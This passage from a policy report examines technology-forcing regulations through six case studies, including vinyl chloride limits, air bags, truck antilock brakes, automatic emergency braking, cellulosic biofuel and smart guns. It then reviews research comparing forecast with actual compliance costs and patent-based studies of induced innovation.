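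The limit took effect in April 1975, and most plants met it within about two years. In 1995, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the industry had spent $228–278 million, compared with a forecast of about $1 billion. Snell had gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and talking to the industry, a method better suited to pricing known equipment than to anticipating a new process. The plants also recovered gas that they had been losing and could use as raw material.

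The structure of the industry also helped. Only 21 companies made PVC, at 37 plants, and each controlled the process it had to change. Goodrich could earn money from its rivals by solving the problem first. Workers had died, which made it hard for the government to back down. OSHA does not deserve all the credit, because the EPA limited emissions from the same plants in 1976, and equipment that recovered the gas helped companies comply with both rules.

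### Air bags

An air bag is a passive restraint, meaning that it protects people without any action on their part. In July 1969, the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said air bags were in the final stages of development and proposed that new cars have them by January 1972. New cars already had seat belts, but only 20–30% of occupants wore a lap belt and 1–5% a lap and shoulder belt. The final rule, the crash protection standard described earlier, did not name air bags, but carmakers said nothing else could satisfy it. By the time they went to court, the deadline for complete passive protection was August 1975.

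The automakers that sued argued mainly that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). Congress had refused the industry's request to tie safety standards to the pace of its innovation, so the agency could set standards that manufacturers would meet only by spending more on safety research, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. The court thought air bags were close to ready. GM, which did not join the suit, had said in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection. The supplier Eaton expected to solve "in the near future" the danger that air bags posed to a child standing near the dashboard.

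The carmakers won because the rule did not specify how stiff the neck should be on the dummy used to measure injuries. Two dummies that met the specifications could record very different forces on the head in the same crash, so a manufacturer could not be sure that its car would pass the government's test. The court sent the rule back to the agency, and the passive requirement could not take effect until there was a better dummy.

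Politics then delayed the passive-restraint mandate much longer. Some manufacturers met an interim rule with belts that stopped the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had fastened them. Drivers hated these interlocks, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring them. GM sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags from 1974 to 1976 before dropping the option. In December 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible but chose a voluntary trial instead of a mandate. His successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in 1977, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration rescinded that order in 1981. By then, carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic seat belts that owners could detach.

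In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by dropping its entire passive-restraint requirement without considering a rule that allowed only air bags. The decision meant that an agency had to justify repealing a rule as well as adopting one, which made it less likely that manufacturers would suddenly be released from a mandate, though it did not order NHTSA to require air bags.

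In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered passive restraints for 1987 to 1990 models, unless states with two thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws. Many states passed seat-belt laws, but too few met her conditions, so the order stood. Carmakers at first relied heavily on automatic belts. By 1990, Chrysler was fitting driver's air bags as standard to the cars it built in America, and buyers had begun to want them. In 1991, Congress required air bags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later.

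Early air bags had to restrain an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, so they inflated with enough force to kill a child or a short driver sitting close to the bag. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, counts more than 290 such deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. NHTSA allowed less forceful bags in 1997 and began requiring designs that protect smaller people too in 2000. By its estimate, front air bags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. The benefit far exceeded the harm, but the court's 1972 opinion shows that engineers knew of the risk to children almost two decades before most cars had air bags.

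Technology explains less of the air-bag delay than the carmakers claimed, since GM was selling cars with air bags by 1974. Seat belts were cheap and worked well when worn, so opponents of the air-bag rule could always propose another way to get people to wear them. Carmakers could also get relief more easily than under the exhaust limits, because NHTSA had written the air-bag rule itself and could postpone it whenever a new administration took office.

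### Truck antilock brakes

NHTSA enforced its first rule on truck brakes before the equipment worked reliably. A heavy truck takes much longer to stop than a car, and if its wheels lock, the trailer can swing round and hit other traffic. In 1970, the agency proposed requiring trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. This was a performance standard, but most manufacturers said they could meet it only with stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer on each axle that senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake.

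Some cars and aircraft already had antilock brakes, and some trucks met the stopping distance easily, but it was hard to make every mass-produced truck meet it. GM found that stopping distances could differ by as much as 20% between similar trucks because of variation in the brake parts. If the limit is 245 feet and the worst truck needs 20% more distance than the best, the best has to stop in about 204 feet for every truck to pass. Manufacturers therefore fitted stronger brakes than the limit required, and strong front brakes made a truck hard to control if the antilock device failed.

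NHTSA raised the stopping-distance limit to 245 feet, then 258, 277 and finally 293. It made the last two changes only after the rule took effect for trucks in March 1975. By then, manufacturers had designed their brakes for the shorter distances.

The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) records how antilock systems failed on the road. Radio interference made some systems malfunction and brakes fail without warning. In some trucks the warning light never came on when the system failed, and in others it flashed constantly, so drivers or fleet managers disconnected it. Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses as soon as the buses arrived. A haulage company found 65% of the devices on its trailers faulty in one spot check and 48% in a later survey, and a GM check found 59% faulty.

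These checks covered few vehicles, and the companies that ran the checks had reason to dislike the rule because antilock systems added $1,200 to $1,500 to the cost of a truck. But NHTSA had little evidence of its own. It had tested only three tractor-trailers with the new brakes since the rule took effect, and in July 1976 it admitted that it had not checked any new trucks for compliance. The court accepted that trucks needed better brakes but found that many of the new brakes might be more dangerous than the old ones. It struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles per hour until the agency could show that antilock brakes were reliable in use.

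The industry had already been through months of confusion. Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA* (1976), a trade-press report, describes manufacturers who built trucks without the devices for a time and then did not know what to do. After the 1978 ruling, American manufacturers stopped developing the devices. One supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 in 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). Like the outside supplier in the earlier two-carmaker game, the suppliers had invested in a market that existed only because of the rule.

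Development continued in Europe, where some hauliers bought antilock brakes before any rule required them. From October 1991, countries that adopted the new European standard required them on new types of heavy truck. NHTSA studied the European experience, then followed 200 American tractors with antilock brakes for two years and recorded 19 failed components.

In March 1995, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required antilock brakes on new truck tractors from 1997 and on air-braked trailers and other air-braked trucks from 1998. The new rule didn't require front brakes as strong as the earlier rule had. It also required antilock systems to measure wheel slip and adjust the brakes in response, because a pure performance standard would have needed tests on many surfaces with many loads. By then the rule was much closer to a best-available-technology standard than to a technology-forcing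 one.

This second rule lasted, though its effect on safety was modest. In 2010, NHTSA estimated that antilock brakes on tractors had reduced tractor-trailer crashes by about 3%, with no statistically significant change in fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* records that the agency refused to repeal the rule when a petitioner claimed that antilock brakes increased fatal crashes.

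The first rule gave suppliers a reason to build antilock systems in large numbers, but the deadline left too little time to test them on ordinary trucks with ordinary maintenance. A year or two of trials with a few hundred vehicles would probably have revealed the radio interference and the faulty warning lights. Ruckelshaus had worried about this kind of failure when he introduced catalytic converters in California first.

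### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. It became common in American cars without a mandate. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed to make it standard on nearly all their vehicles by 2022, and by late 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*). Critics said, however, that only a regulation could ensure that the systems were effective.

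In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule to force further development of automatic braking. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. They must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 miles per hour and with a pedestrian at up to 45, and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. It had proposed giving carmakers three years to comply but gave most of them until September 2029.

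The 62-mile-per-hour requirement is difficult to meet because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. Under hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 50 metres to stop from 62 miles per hour, compared with about 12 from half that speed. The system therefore has to start braking while the obstacle is still far away, when it is harder to tell a stopped car from a shadow or a sign. If it brakes sooner, it will also brake unnecessarily more often, which annoys drivers and can cause rear-end crashes.

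The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024, the agency corrected some details but kept the main requirements. The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). In response, Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* says that NHTSA had already shown that the requirements were feasible. Both claims could be true, since one model can pass the tests while most of a company's range can't.

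The new Trump administration reviewed the rule, and the court put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. It cited preliminary tests of 2025 models. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that these tests show current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal an unnecessary delay and found it odd that the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the extension was still a proposal and the 2029 deadline remained in law, although some press reports described the extension as settled.

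*NHTSA*, a report on the proposal in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify their vehicles and so could not legally sell them. This is the commitment problem again, with a ban on sales as the threat. Unlike the fuel-economy relief of the 1980s, the proposal does not reward companies for a last-minute failure, because it came almost three years before the deadline. But a carmaker that prepared for 2029 would lose part of its advantage, and those that did not prepare would have some reason to expect another extension.

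### Cellulosic biofuel

In 2007, Congress set a rising quota for cellulosic biofuel, from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022. Most American ethanol comes from the starch in maize kernels, which is easy to ferment. Cellulosic fuel comes from stalks, wood and grass, and producers first have to break down their tough fibres into sugar. Researchers could do this in the laboratory with acids or enzymes, but nobody in the United States was doing it on a commercial scale. The firms that hoped to supply the technology were too optimistic, the opposite of the vinyl chloride manufacturers' mistake.

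The law required refiners and importers of petrol and diesel to buy the fuel, but did not require the companies trying to make it to produce any. Each year, the EPA had to forecast production and, if the forecast was below the target in the law, lower the quota to match. If there was too little fuel to buy, refiners could buy credits from the EPA instead. The EPA forecast several million gallons for each of 2010 and 2011, but producers delivered none that counted towards the quota. It then forecast 8.65 million gallons for 2012.

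In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the 2012 quota for cellulosic fuel. The EPA had argued that a high forecast would encourage production, but the court held that the law called for a neutral one. It summed up the EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court distinguished the quota from a technology-forcing standard, which applies to the companies expected to innovate. The quota applied to refiners, who could do little to develop cellulosic fuel.

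By 2022, the EPA had cut the quota for cellulosic fuel from 16 billion gallons to 0.63 billion, about 4% of the original. Most of that was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the EPA had begun to count as cellulosic fuel in 2014. Liquid fuel from stalks and wood remained a tiny part of the total. Large plants opened in Kansas and Iowa, but they struggled to process dirty, uneven plant material, and several closed within a few years.

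Carmakers also depended on suppliers for much of the catalytic converter, so a mandate can succeed even when the regulated firms rely on others to innovate. But a carmaker without a converter risked losing its sales, which gave it a strong reason to pay suppliers, share designs and test their products. Refiners' obligation to use cellulosic fuel shrank if producers failed to make it. If regulators correctly forecast that none would be produced in a given year, refiners would have no obligation that year, so they had no reason to help a competitor to petrol succeed.

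The quota gave producers an incentive by guaranteeing buyers for whatever they made. It could not make the technology work, and it did not guarantee a profit, because refiners could usually buy credits if the fuel cost too much. Fining producers for missing production targets would have been worse, because a young company could avoid the fine by never entering the business. Research grants or a guaranteed price would have addressed the producers' problem more directly. But the plants failed even though the government offered grants, loans and a tax credit, which suggests that the technology itself was the larger obstacle.

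### New Jersey's smart-gun law and California's trigger

A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, whom it recognises by, for example, a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch. In 2002, when companies had built prototypes but nobody was selling such a gun in America, New Jersey passed a law that would ban dealers from selling other handguns, with a few exceptions. The ban would start three years after the state's attorney general determined that a smart handgun was on sale anywhere in the country. Opponents predicted that the electronics would fail when an owner needed the gun.

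In 2014, the German company Armatix tried to sell a pistol that worked only near a matching watch. After customers protested, a gun shop near Los Angeles that had displayed the pistol denied selling it. Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, said he would sell it but changed his mind within about a day, after receiving death threats. Protesters cited a New Jersey law under which a single sale in another state could start a three-year countdown to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey. Later that year, the state's attorney general found that the Armatix pistol did not meet the law's definition of a smart gun, so selling it would not have started the countdown.

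Under the law, the first sale of a smart gun would hurt dealers and their customers, who had nothing to gain from it. Dealers earned most of their income from ordinary handguns, and their customers wanted to keep buying them. Loretta Weinberg, one of the law's sponsors, came to see it as an obstacle to the guns it was meant to promote. In 2019, New Jersey replaced it with a law that requires dealers to stock at least one smart gun once a state commission has approved a model.

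New Jersey's law explains only part of the hostility to smart guns. In 2000, two years before the state passed it, gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson for agreeing with the federal government to develop smart guns, among other measures. Without the law, Armatix might still have struggled to find dealers in any state, but the law gave opponents a much stronger reason to stop even one dealer from selling its gun.

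California's exhaust law of 1960, which made controls compulsory once the state had certified two devices, also made an obligation depend on the appearance of a technology. Both laws gave established firms a reason to hold back, much as the ratchet effect does. But the Californian law worked, because four differences in its design or setting kept those firms from blocking it:

- **What started the obligation.** California relied on a test by a state board. New Jersey relied on a sale, so it needed a dealer willing to make one.
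- **Who could start it.** Chemical companies and their partners could submit a device without the carmakers' permission. A smart-gun maker had to sell through shops that depended on the existing product.
- **Who gained.** A certified device promised its maker a large market, even though the carmakers' own systems later took that market away. A New Jersey ban would have helped Armatix, but it would have hurt the dealers Armatix needed.
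- **What customers lost.** Car buyers paid somewhat more for a car that still did its job. Many gun owners thought that they would lose a product they trusted.

New Jersey could have removed dealers' power to block the mandate by relying on a laboratory test, as California did, or by setting a start date, but neither change would have made gun owners trust the technology.

### Comparing the six mandates

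An industry's readiness at the start does not predict these results well. PVC plants were further from the 1 ppm vinyl chloride limit than carmakers were from a working air bag, yet they complied about 20 years sooner. The consequences of falling short seem to have mattered more. A PVC plant could put its workers in respirators, so OSHA could enforce the limit without closing the plant, and the firm still had a reason to improve. A carmaker that fails the braking rule cannot sell the car, which makes the government hesitate. Refiners faced little consequence for falling short, because their quota fell whenever the technology failed.

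These six cases differ too much to prove this explanation. The truck brakes also show that firm enforcement can do harm when nobody has tested the product in ordinary use.

| Mandate | Prior feasibility | Who had to innovate | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | No plant known to have reached 1 ppm, but better cleaning methods existed | PVC and gas manufacturers, which the rule covered | Firm, with respirators as a fallback | Most plants complied within about two years, for far less than forecast |
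| Air bags, first proposed 1969 | Advanced prototypes, on sale by 1974 | Carmakers and their suppliers | Repeatedly postponed, rescinded in 1981, then restored | Compulsory in all new cars by 1998; early designs killed some occupants |
| Truck antilock brakes, 1975 and 1995 | Worked in trials in 1975, but unreliable in mass production; proven by 1995 | Truck makers and brake suppliers | Enforced from 1975 until a court struck down the key limits in 1978; new rule in 1995 | First rule failed; second brought universal adoption |
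| Automatic emergency braking, 2024 | Already common, but weak at high speed and in the dark | Carmakers and sensor suppliers | Deadline of 2029, with a delay to 2031 proposed | Undecided in late 2026 |
| Cellulosic biofuel, 2007 | Laboratory and pilot scale | Fuel producers, while the obligation fell on refiners | Quota cut each year to match expected output | About 4% of the 2022 target, mostly landfill gas |
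| New Jersey smart guns, 2002 | Prototypes | Gun makers, who needed willing dealers | Never began, because it depended on a first sale | Dealers refused to sell; state replaced the law in 2019 |

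## Predicted and actual compliance costs

The vinyl chloride limit cost industry about a quarter of what forecasters had expected, while cellulosic biofuel never became as cheap as Congress had hoped. To find out which outcome is more typical, researchers compare the cost an agency predicted when it issued a rule with an estimate made after the rule took effect. If actual costs are usually lower, induced innovation may be one reason, but agencies may also have misjudged how many firms the rules would affect or how much pollution those firms would remove.

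### How often forecasts were too high

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 of 28 rules and underestimated it for only three. Their working paper of the same title (1999) covers 25 of these comparisons in more detail. The researchers searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules. They included a rule if an experienced agency had published a forecast of its cost and someone, usually an academic or independent analyst, had later made a fairly detailed estimate of the actual cost. They could find no detailed figures for some rules that experts thought were well documented. The final list had 18 American federal rules, four from California and three from other countries.

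Harrington and colleagues called a forecast accurate if the outcome was within 25% of it, or within the range the agency had given. They judged the amount of pollution removed and the cost of removing each unit separately from the total cost:

| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
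| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

State and foreign agencies made half of the overestimates of unit cost. The EPA overestimated unit cost for three rules and underestimated it for four, while OSHA overestimated it for three and underestimated it for two.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed eight OSHA rules in 1995. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports that the forecast was higher than the actual cost wherever the office gave figures. That is slightly too strong, because Harrington and colleagues, drawing on the same review, list a rule on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, that cost a little more than OSHA had predicted.

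Later reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. In 2005 the White House budget office compared forecasts with outcomes for 40 rules and found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 accurate forecasts, though it took some of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

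Anderson and Sherwood (2002) compared predicted and actual price increases for 11 vehicle emission standards and six fuel rules. According to Simpson's summary, most of the predictions were too high, but the EPA's were closer than the industry's. However, early prices can understate a standard's cost because carmakers may absorb it at first.

### Total cost and cost per ton

Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to remove 100 tons of pollution each, at $1,000 a ton. Only 60 plants do so, and each ton costs them $1,200. (These figures are invented.)

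| | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons removed | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| Cost per ton | $1,000 | $1,200 | +20% |
| Total cost | $10 million | $7.2 million | −28% |

The total is 28% below the forecast even though each ton cost 20% more than expected, so the lower total does not come from a cheaper way to remove pollution. Using a 25% margin, Harrington and colleagues would class the forecast of total cost as an overestimate and the forecast of unit cost as accurate.

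The other 40 plants may have ignored the rule, in which case its total cost and its benefits were both lower. They may have cut their pollution earlier for other reasons, so the air is as clean as the agency promised, but the rule caused less of the improvement. Or the agency may have exempted them after making its forecast.

OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, cost industry far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. The unit cost was higher than expected. A high unit cost can even help lower total spending, because it gives firms more reason not to comply.

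OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplaces also cost less than forecast, partly because technology forcing failed. OSHA had expected new smelting technology to clean the air. The only American smelter to use one of the new processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process remained undeveloped. Employers relied on respirators and hygiene instead, and the air in their plants still contained extremely high levels of lead several years later. A simple count of overestimated costs would include both this rule and the vinyl chloride rule, even though vinyl chloride manufacturers did develop a better process.

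### Why forecasts are wrong

Agencies usually base their cost forecasts on existing equipment because they may have to convince a court that firms can comply. The Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA concentrated on conventional controls for this reason. Under a performance standard, firms use that equipment only if they can't find anything cheaper, so its price is closer to the maximum cost of compliance than to the average.

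In 1986, the research organisation RAND estimated the cost of restricting CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody could yet produce the substitute refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. RAND did not foresee this innovation, and its estimate was too high. The EPA's 1988 forecast, made after two years of intense research on substitutes, was closer to the actual cost.

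Compliance sometimes requires only a change in habits. Regulators expected a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and destroyed only three.

Agencies may also weaken a rule without updating its cost forecast. They often propose a strict version and soften it when industry objects. Morgenstern and Landy (1997) found such cost-saving changes in all 12 rules they examined. Agencies make some changes days before publication, often without involving their economists. However, Harrington and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that the published forecasts omit these changes.

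Much of an agency's information about compliance costs comes from the firms it regulates, which have reason to exaggerate them. Hart Hodges (1997) compared forecasts, mostly from industry, with the actual costs of 12 rules. Every forecast was too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Some firms may quote the price of standard equipment because they don't want to pay engineers to look for something cheaper before the rule is final. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected, since firms complain when an agency's forecast is too low but have no reason to when it is too high.

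Harrington and colleagues point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of public works, even though new technology should make those cheaper too. A likely explanation is that an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate. Firms facing regulation usually want to stop or weaken the rule, which gives them a reason to estimate high. Part of the gap between predicted and actual compliance costs therefore probably reflects who supplied the figures.

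Forecasters also need a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the rule. Forecasts for the 1990 sulphur dioxide limits missed about two million tons of cuts that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. A study that starts measuring when a rule takes effect will miss any earlier cuts. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) estimates that printing and paper plants made important cuts in toxic emissions after the EPA published its final rules but before they took effect.

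Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, used 28 studies of 13 EPA rules to look for the causes of errors in the agency's cost estimates. They found baseline errors for eight rules and a failure to allow properly for innovation for six, including the renewable fuel quota, for which the EPA had expected too much innovation. Firms complied in unexpected ways with 10 of the 13 rules. The evidence was too thin to show whether the EPA generally overestimates costs. The review later appeared in a journal as *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023).

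The costs of rules that give firms more choice are harder to forecast. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules in Harrington and colleagues' sample that used charges, tradable permits or similar incentives. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) adds that flexibility helps firms cope with unexpected developments. These savings need not involve new technology, since firms may only be choosing the cheapest of several known methods.

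### The EPA's study of its own rules

The EPA (2014) published four case studies covering five rules and reported that a shortage of cost data had often limited the studies. The table gives the results as Fraas and colleagues describe them, with partial explanations.

| Rule | Actual cost compared with forecast | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper "cluster" rule, 1998 | Equipment cost about 55% less | Some mills switched away from bleached paper |
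| Pulp mill air limits, 2001 | Equipment cost about 25% less at mills that used a flexible option | Mills could meet one limit for the whole site |
| Arsenic in drinking water, 2001 | Unclear | Many water systems used a treatment that was still in pilot tests when the EPA made its forecast |
| Limits on the soil fumigant methyl bromide, 2004–2008 | Probably lower for Californian strawberry growers | Farms had higher yields than the EPA assumed |
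| Locomotive emissions, 1998 | Probably higher for some types | Fuel prices rose, and more suppliers than expected each had to pay to certify equipment |

The arsenic rule is the clearest example of new technology in this group, but nobody knows whether the treatment made compliance cheaper than forecast. The paper mills' savings are also uncertain. A mill that stopped making bleached paper needed less pollution equipment but may have lost profitable sales, and the study of that switch did not measure any such loss. Railways rebuilt only 6% of their long-distance engines to the new standard, perhaps because they preferred higher running costs to an expensive rebuild.

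### How reliable the comparisons are

Simpson argues that counting overestimates cannot show that forecasts are biased, meaning wrong on average. Suppose nine out of ten rules cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts $100 million every time is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Costs might well follow this pattern if firms usually find a cheap solution but occasionally face a very expensive failure.

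Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading because it can make an unbiased forecast look too high. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency correctly forecasts the average, 100. The ratio is 2 in the first case and two thirds in the second, so the average ratio is 1.33 and the forecast looks a third too high.

Simpson instead fitted the equation

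*actual cost = a + b × forecast*

to 18 rules. Unbiased forecasts should give *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. He estimated *b* at 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But his estimate is also compatible with a value of about 0.8, at which each extra dollar of forecast cost brings only 80 cents of actual cost. Eight of the rules were Dutch and only one came from the EPA, so the test says little about American environmental rules in particular. Its clearer result is how inaccurate individual forecasts were, since they ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

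Few rules have had their predicted costs checked against actual costs. Knappenberger, in an opinion article critical of the EPA, quotes a 1999 finding by Congress's auditors that only five of 101 economically significant EPA rules issued from 1981 to 1998 had been studied retrospectively. Researchers tend to choose rules with good data. About half of the studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern two emission-trading programmes for power plants, which report detailed figures to the government. Economists also like to study permit markets, where overestimates seem to be especially common, so the sample may exaggerate how often costs are overestimated. But it may also miss some large overestimates, because an agency that greatly overestimates a rule's cost may never issue the rule.

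Forecasts and later estimates can also omit the same costs. Both usually leave out managers' time, disrupted production and the research that a firm gave up to work on compliance, and both can miss lost product quality. If a firm is forecast to spend $10 million on equipment and does so, the forecast looks accurate even if the firm also loses $5 million in sales.

Estimates of hidden costs vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of the steel industry in which each dollar of reported pollution spending raised total costs by as much as $12, and a study of 11 industries in which it raised them by 80 cents. In the second study, savings elsewhere in production more than offset any hidden costs.

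### How much induced innovation explains

No study reliably estimates what percentage of the overestimates in compliance costs is due to cheaper technology, and Harrington and colleagues say their sample is too small to separate the causes. By a rough count from their 1999 case list, agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules. For five of these, they did not overestimate the unit cost, so cheaper technology cannot be the main explanation.

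Among the other seven, vinyl chloride and CFCs are the clearest cases of firms developing something new because of a rule. Textile mills reduced cotton dust partly as a by-product of modernising to meet foreign competition. Cheaper rail transport explains some of the savings on sulphur dioxide, although scrubbers also worked better than forecasters had assumed. Induced innovation clearly explains much of the gap for two of the 12 rules and may have contributed to some of the remaining five in this group. These counts of rules do not show what share of the savings came from innovation.

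A new technology that appears after a rule may not be a result of it. Complying with a 2004 EPA rule on paint fumes cost car factories far less than expected because they changed their paints instead of installing equipment to clean the air. But Fraas and colleagues report that several manufacturers were working on such paints before the EPA issued the rule, partly because of competition.

The gap between forecast and actual costs can also understate induced innovation. If firms develop a cheaper method while a rule is under discussion, the agency can include it in the final forecast, which then proves accurate. This happened to some extent with CFCs between 1986 and 1988.

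Many of the rules in these studies were also less demanding than a true technology-forcing standard, because the agency had already identified a way to comply. The cost of that method set a rough upper limit on compliance costs, and firms could look for cheaper methods. A standard that no existing method can meet has no such limit, so past overestimates are a poor guide to its cost.

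## Patent and research-spending studies

Patents and research budgets are more direct evidence of invention than compliance costs. Economists can use them to examine whether research on a problem grew after a rule, and whether it grew faster than research on similar problems the rule did not cover.

### What patents and budgets measure

Research spending measures effort, including effort on projects that fail. Its main drawback is a lack of detail. Popp (2001) points out in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that American figures for spending on air pollution research begin in 1972 but don't separate sulphur dioxide from other pollutants. Another drawback is that some extra spending only raises researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found.

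Each patent lists an owner, a date and a technical classification, so researchers can count inventions for a single device. Most studies date a patent by the year the inventor applied, because applications follow research spending closely and the patent office takes about two years to decide.

Patent counts give every patent equal weight, although a few are very valuable and many are worthless. Firms also keep some inventions secret, and their willingness to patent changes over time. Popp partly corrects for the changes over time by using each year's pollution patents as a share of all patents. Secrecy is less of a problem in chemicals, where competitors can analyse a product and copy it. Patent counts can also miss engineering work, such as three years spent making a catalyst survive rough roads, because it may produce nothing to patent.

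### Car exhaust standards

*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) is the study closest to technology forcing. It covers the American exhaust standards of 1970 to 1998 and finds that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response, and that American firms became more innovative than foreign ones for a time.

In the 2007 working paper, Lee and colleagues searched American patents by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, such as those for power station catalysts. This left 2,098 patents owned by firms, somewhat more than half of them from suppliers. The number filed each year rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 until the late 1980s and then rose again.

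As a measure of how strict the rules were, they used the estimated cost of emission equipment per car. Their model has roughly this form:

*expected patents in year t = exp(a + b × equipment cost in year t − 1 + other factors)*

They estimated a separate *b* for each of seven periods. A positive *b* means that firms filed more patents after years of higher cost within that period. *b* was positive and statistically significant for 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two Clean Air Acts that required the largest improvements, and this held for carmakers and suppliers separately. The total number of car patents did not explain the pattern, so the increases were not just part of a general rise in car research.

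For 1978–81, *b* was slightly negative, although the limits kept tightening until 1981. Congress had postponed them in 1977, which may have reduced the pressure. The industry may also have done most of its inventing by then, since the three-way converter already existed. The fifteen firms with the most patents included five carmakers: GM, Ford, Toyota, Nissan and Honda. Chrysler was not among them, which fits its low research spending in the 1970s.

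The evidence that American firms pulled ahead of foreign firms is weak. When Lee and colleagues controlled for the number of patents foreign firms filed, the effect for the six leading American firms in the early 1970s was significant only at the 10% level. It disappeared when they used average equipment costs over three years instead of the previous year's costs. They found no American lead in the 1990s. Foreign carmakers faced the same limits on their American sales, so this comparison shows only whether American firms reacted more strongly.

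A more basic weakness is that every firm faced the same limits at the same time. Adding firms therefore does little to separate the effect of the law from anything else that changed in the same year, and the study in effect compares 29 years with one another. The estimate for 1970–73 also depends on very little variation in cost, because the researchers assumed that equipment costs were constant from 1970 to 1972. The timing is still persuasive, since patenting rose around both of the demanding laws and was low in the long gap between them.

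### Spending and patents across industries

Studies that compare many industries don't rely on the effects of a single law. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) studied American manufacturing industries, using each industry's spending on pollution reduction as a measure of how strictly the government regulated it. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reports that a 1% increase in this spending was associated with a 0.15% increase in total research spending. At that rate, an industry whose pollution spending doubled would spend about 11% more on research. Jaffe and Palmer found no significant link between pollution spending and the number of patents.

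Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind, which may explain the second result. If 2% of an industry's patents concern pollution, a rule that increases those by half adds only 1% to the total, and ordinary year-to-year variation would hide it. Smita Brunnermeier and Mark Cohen (2003) counted only environmental patents, in 146 manufacturing industries from 1983 to 1992. They found a small but significant increase in these patents when spending on pollution control rose. More frequent government inspections had no additional effect.

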